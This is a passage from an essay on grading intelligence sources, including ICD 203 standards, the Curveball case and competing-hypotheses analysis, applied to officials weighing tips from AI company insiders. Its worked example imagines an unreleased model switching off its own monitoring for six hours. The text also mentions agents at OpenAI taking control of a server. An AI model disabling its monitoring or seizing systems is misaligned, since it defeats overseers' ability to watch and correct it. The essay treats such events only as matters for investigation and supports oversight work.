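Officers are supposed to grade a source's reliability (A to F) separately from the accuracy of the report (1 to 6), because a reliable source can be wrong and an unreliable one can be right. In practice they often don't. Samet describes a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of reports that officers had graded during an Army field exercise. Matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3 made up 87% of the ratings, and B2 alone made up 74%.

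Some matching between the two grades is natural, since reliable sources are right more often. But if an officer gives a report a 2 only because its source is a B, the number adds no information, and a reader who uses both grades counts the source's reliability twice. When three-quarters of reports have the same grade, the grades also do little to help readers decide which reports to trust.

Samet then tested 37 Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. About three-quarters of them treated the two ratings as closely linked. When they judged whether a report was true, the number influenced them much more than the letter. They also disagreed widely about what probability each grade stood for, so an officer who wrote "probably true" could not know how the reader would understand it.

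Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility*, asked 74 intelligence analysts and 175 other people to rate information with different combinations of source and report grades. The source's grade had more effect than the report's grade on how trustworthy they found the information. But their willingness to use it depended on how accurate they thought it was.

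The top grade for a report is also flawed, Samet points out, because several sources can confirm one another's highly improbable story. An officer who believed the three other sources on Iraq's laboratories were sound could have given Curveball's reports a 1.

### Grading a tip from an AI company

Suppose an engineer at an AI company tells an official that an unreleased model switched off its own monitoring for six hours during a test, and that the company recorded the gap as an equipment failure. The engineer works on another team and heard this from a colleague who had read the logs. The engineer has given the official two tips before. One proved correct, and the official never managed to check the other.

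A reasonable grade is C3. One confirmed tip is too short a record for a B. The story is possible, since agents at OpenAI took control of a server in 2026, but nobody has confirmed it. If a newspaper published the same story the next day, the official should keep the grade at 3 until they knew the newspaper had a different source.

The official then asks the company for the records of every monitoring failure in the past three months, so that the request doesn't point to the engineer. The records show a six-hour gap on the right date. This confirms only the least important part of the tip, much like the buildings that Curveball described correctly, so it doesn't justify a grade of 1, and even a 2 would be generous. To justify a higher grade, the official would need evidence of what caused the gap, such as a command from the model's account just before it began.

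Most people who report a danger at an AI company do so only once, so an official would grade them F, which means they have no record to judge, not that they are untrustworthy. A grading system based on past performance is therefore less useful for AI whistleblowers than for long-term spies. The official would learn more from a sentence or two about what the person saw directly, who told them the rest, and what they might gain or lose by speaking.

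### What American analysts must tell their readers

American intelligence agencies' analytic standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), call for this kind of description. The standards date from 2007, and the official page *IC Analytic Standards* lists June 2023 as the latest revision. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* says the reforms also gave an ombudsman the job of ensuring that agencies' reports meet the standards.

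*Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), tells analysts to describe the strengths and weaknesses of their sources, including their access, motives and possible bias. A companion directive, ICD 206, covers how to do this. Analysts should also separate what a source reported from their own assumptions, consider other explanations, and say when and why their judgement has changed. ODNI strongly encourages a short summary of which sources matter most to the conclusion and why.

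Such a summary could have made a big difference in 2002. The October estimate described Curveball as "credible". Analysts apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible, but readers naturally took it to mean that he was trustworthy. The estimate would have been harder to misunderstand if it had stated that almost all the information about the laboratories came from one man whom the agencies could not question.

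ICD 203 also sets standard words for probabilities, such as "likely" for 55% to 80% and "unlikely" for 20% to 45%. They make analysts' reports easier to compare, but they don't always suit decisions about rare disasters. In the earlier example of an employee's warning, the official concluded there was a 40% chance that a model was seriously dangerous. Under ICD 203, that danger would be "unlikely". A minister who saw only the word might well stop reading, so it would be better to give the number too.

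The directive separates probability from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence, and tells analysts not to state both in the same sentence. For the engineer's tip, an official might write that there is a roughly even chance that the model switched off its monitoring. The official would then add, in a separate sentence, that confidence in this judgement is low because the engineer did not see the logs and the records so far don't show what caused the gap.

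### Testing the rival explanations

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book published by the CIA, popularised a method for resisting a favourite theory, called the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The explanation with the least evidence against it wins. Applied to the engineer's tip, the table might look like this:

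| Evidence | The model switched off monitoring | Staff switched it off for a test | Equipment failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-hour gap in the records | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| No approved request to stop monitoring | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| "Stop" command from the model's account | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

The table makes it obvious that the gap is useless for choosing between the explanations, and that the official should look for the command.

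Analysis of competing hypotheses performed poorly in an experiment with intelligence analysts. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, gave 50 British analysts a puzzle about which of four fictional tribes a man belonged to. The analysts had 12 clues and knew how large each tribe was. Half of them, chosen at random, had trained in the method and were told to use it. Of these, 36% picked the right tribe, compared with 33% of the others. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

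Only five of the 25 trained analysts based their choice solely on the evidence against each tribe, as the method requires. Three of the 25 used the sizes of the tribes, which the method doesn't mention, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained analysts. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), another analysis of the experiment, found that the trained group's probabilities were less consistent with one another and slightly less accurate than the untrained group's.

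Ignoring how common each explanation is can be a serious mistake. Suppose that monitoring equipment fails 50 times for every time a model switches it off. If a piece of evidence is six times as likely when the model switched the equipment off as when the equipment failed, the odds still favour equipment failure by 50 to 6, and the chance that the model was responsible is about 11%. In a table of competing hypotheses, the same evidence could make the model look clearly responsible.

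The experiment was small, and real intelligence problems are much messier than the puzzle. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, point out that earlier tests of the method used evidence that participants could assume was accurate, whereas real sources vary in reliability. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that doesn't help with a simple problem is unlikely to help with a harder one. Officials could still use the table to decide what evidence to look for next and then estimate probabilities with likelihood ratios.

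### Who should judge the source

Many intelligence agencies separate the officers who handle sources from the analysts who judge what the sources report. An officer who has spent years winning someone's trust may find it hard to accept that the person is lying. In AI policy, the same separation could limit source capture, in which officials become too close to an insider to judge that person's claims well.

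The Curveball case shows how the separation can fail. CIA officers who dealt with the foreign intelligence service had learned worrying things about Curveball, while analysts had become attached to reports that supported their theory. The officer who had argued against Curveball said the CIA's head of operations told her that judging Curveball was a job for the analysts. The head of operations did not remember the conversation but told the WMD Commission that he would have agreed with that view. The commission thought both groups had to help judge a source, with handlers finding out whether the source has the access they claim and analysts testing whether the reports make sense.

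An AI agency could have one official meet a company's employees and record what each of them could have seen and why they might be talking. A colleague who had never met the employees would then use those notes to judge their claims. If either official later found that a source had invented something, the agency would need to withdraw the report and tell everyone who had relied on it. The Defense Department failed to do this, so a known fabricator influenced the case for war.

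### Where the comparison with espionage fails

Unlike enemy states, AI companies need the government's goodwill, and they volunteer some facts even though they have reasons to hide others. An official who treated every company statement as an attempt at deception would miss useful information and discourage honest firms from coming forward.

AI company employees who talk to governments usually risk less than spies do. The Soviet Union executed Oleg Penkovsky in 1963 for passing secrets to Britain and the United States. An AI researcher who contacts a regulator may lose a job or valuable shares, which is serious, but can often speak openly and bring a lawyer. Governments therefore have little reason to recruit employees secretly, and doing so could make companies suspicious of every member of staff who talks to an official. A lawful reporting channel with good protection for those who use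 it would reach more people than secret recruitment.

The most important difference is that governments can pass laws that compel companies to answer. The CIA could only ask the German service for Curveball's transcripts. A regulator with the right powers can demand a company's logs, question its staff and fine it for a false answer, so it can investigate a doubtful tip instead of arguing at length about the source's character. The EU's AI Office has some of these powers. Officials in Washington rely mainly on voluntary agreements, so they are closer to the CIA's position.

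Officials tracking AI have a harder time checking what insiders tell them than intelligence agencies do. The United States could photograph Soviet missile sites without permission, but satellites cannot show what an unreleased model can do. Many warnings from AI staff are also predictions, so nobody can check them by physical search, as investigators did when they looked for the reported mobile laboratories in Iraq after the invasion.
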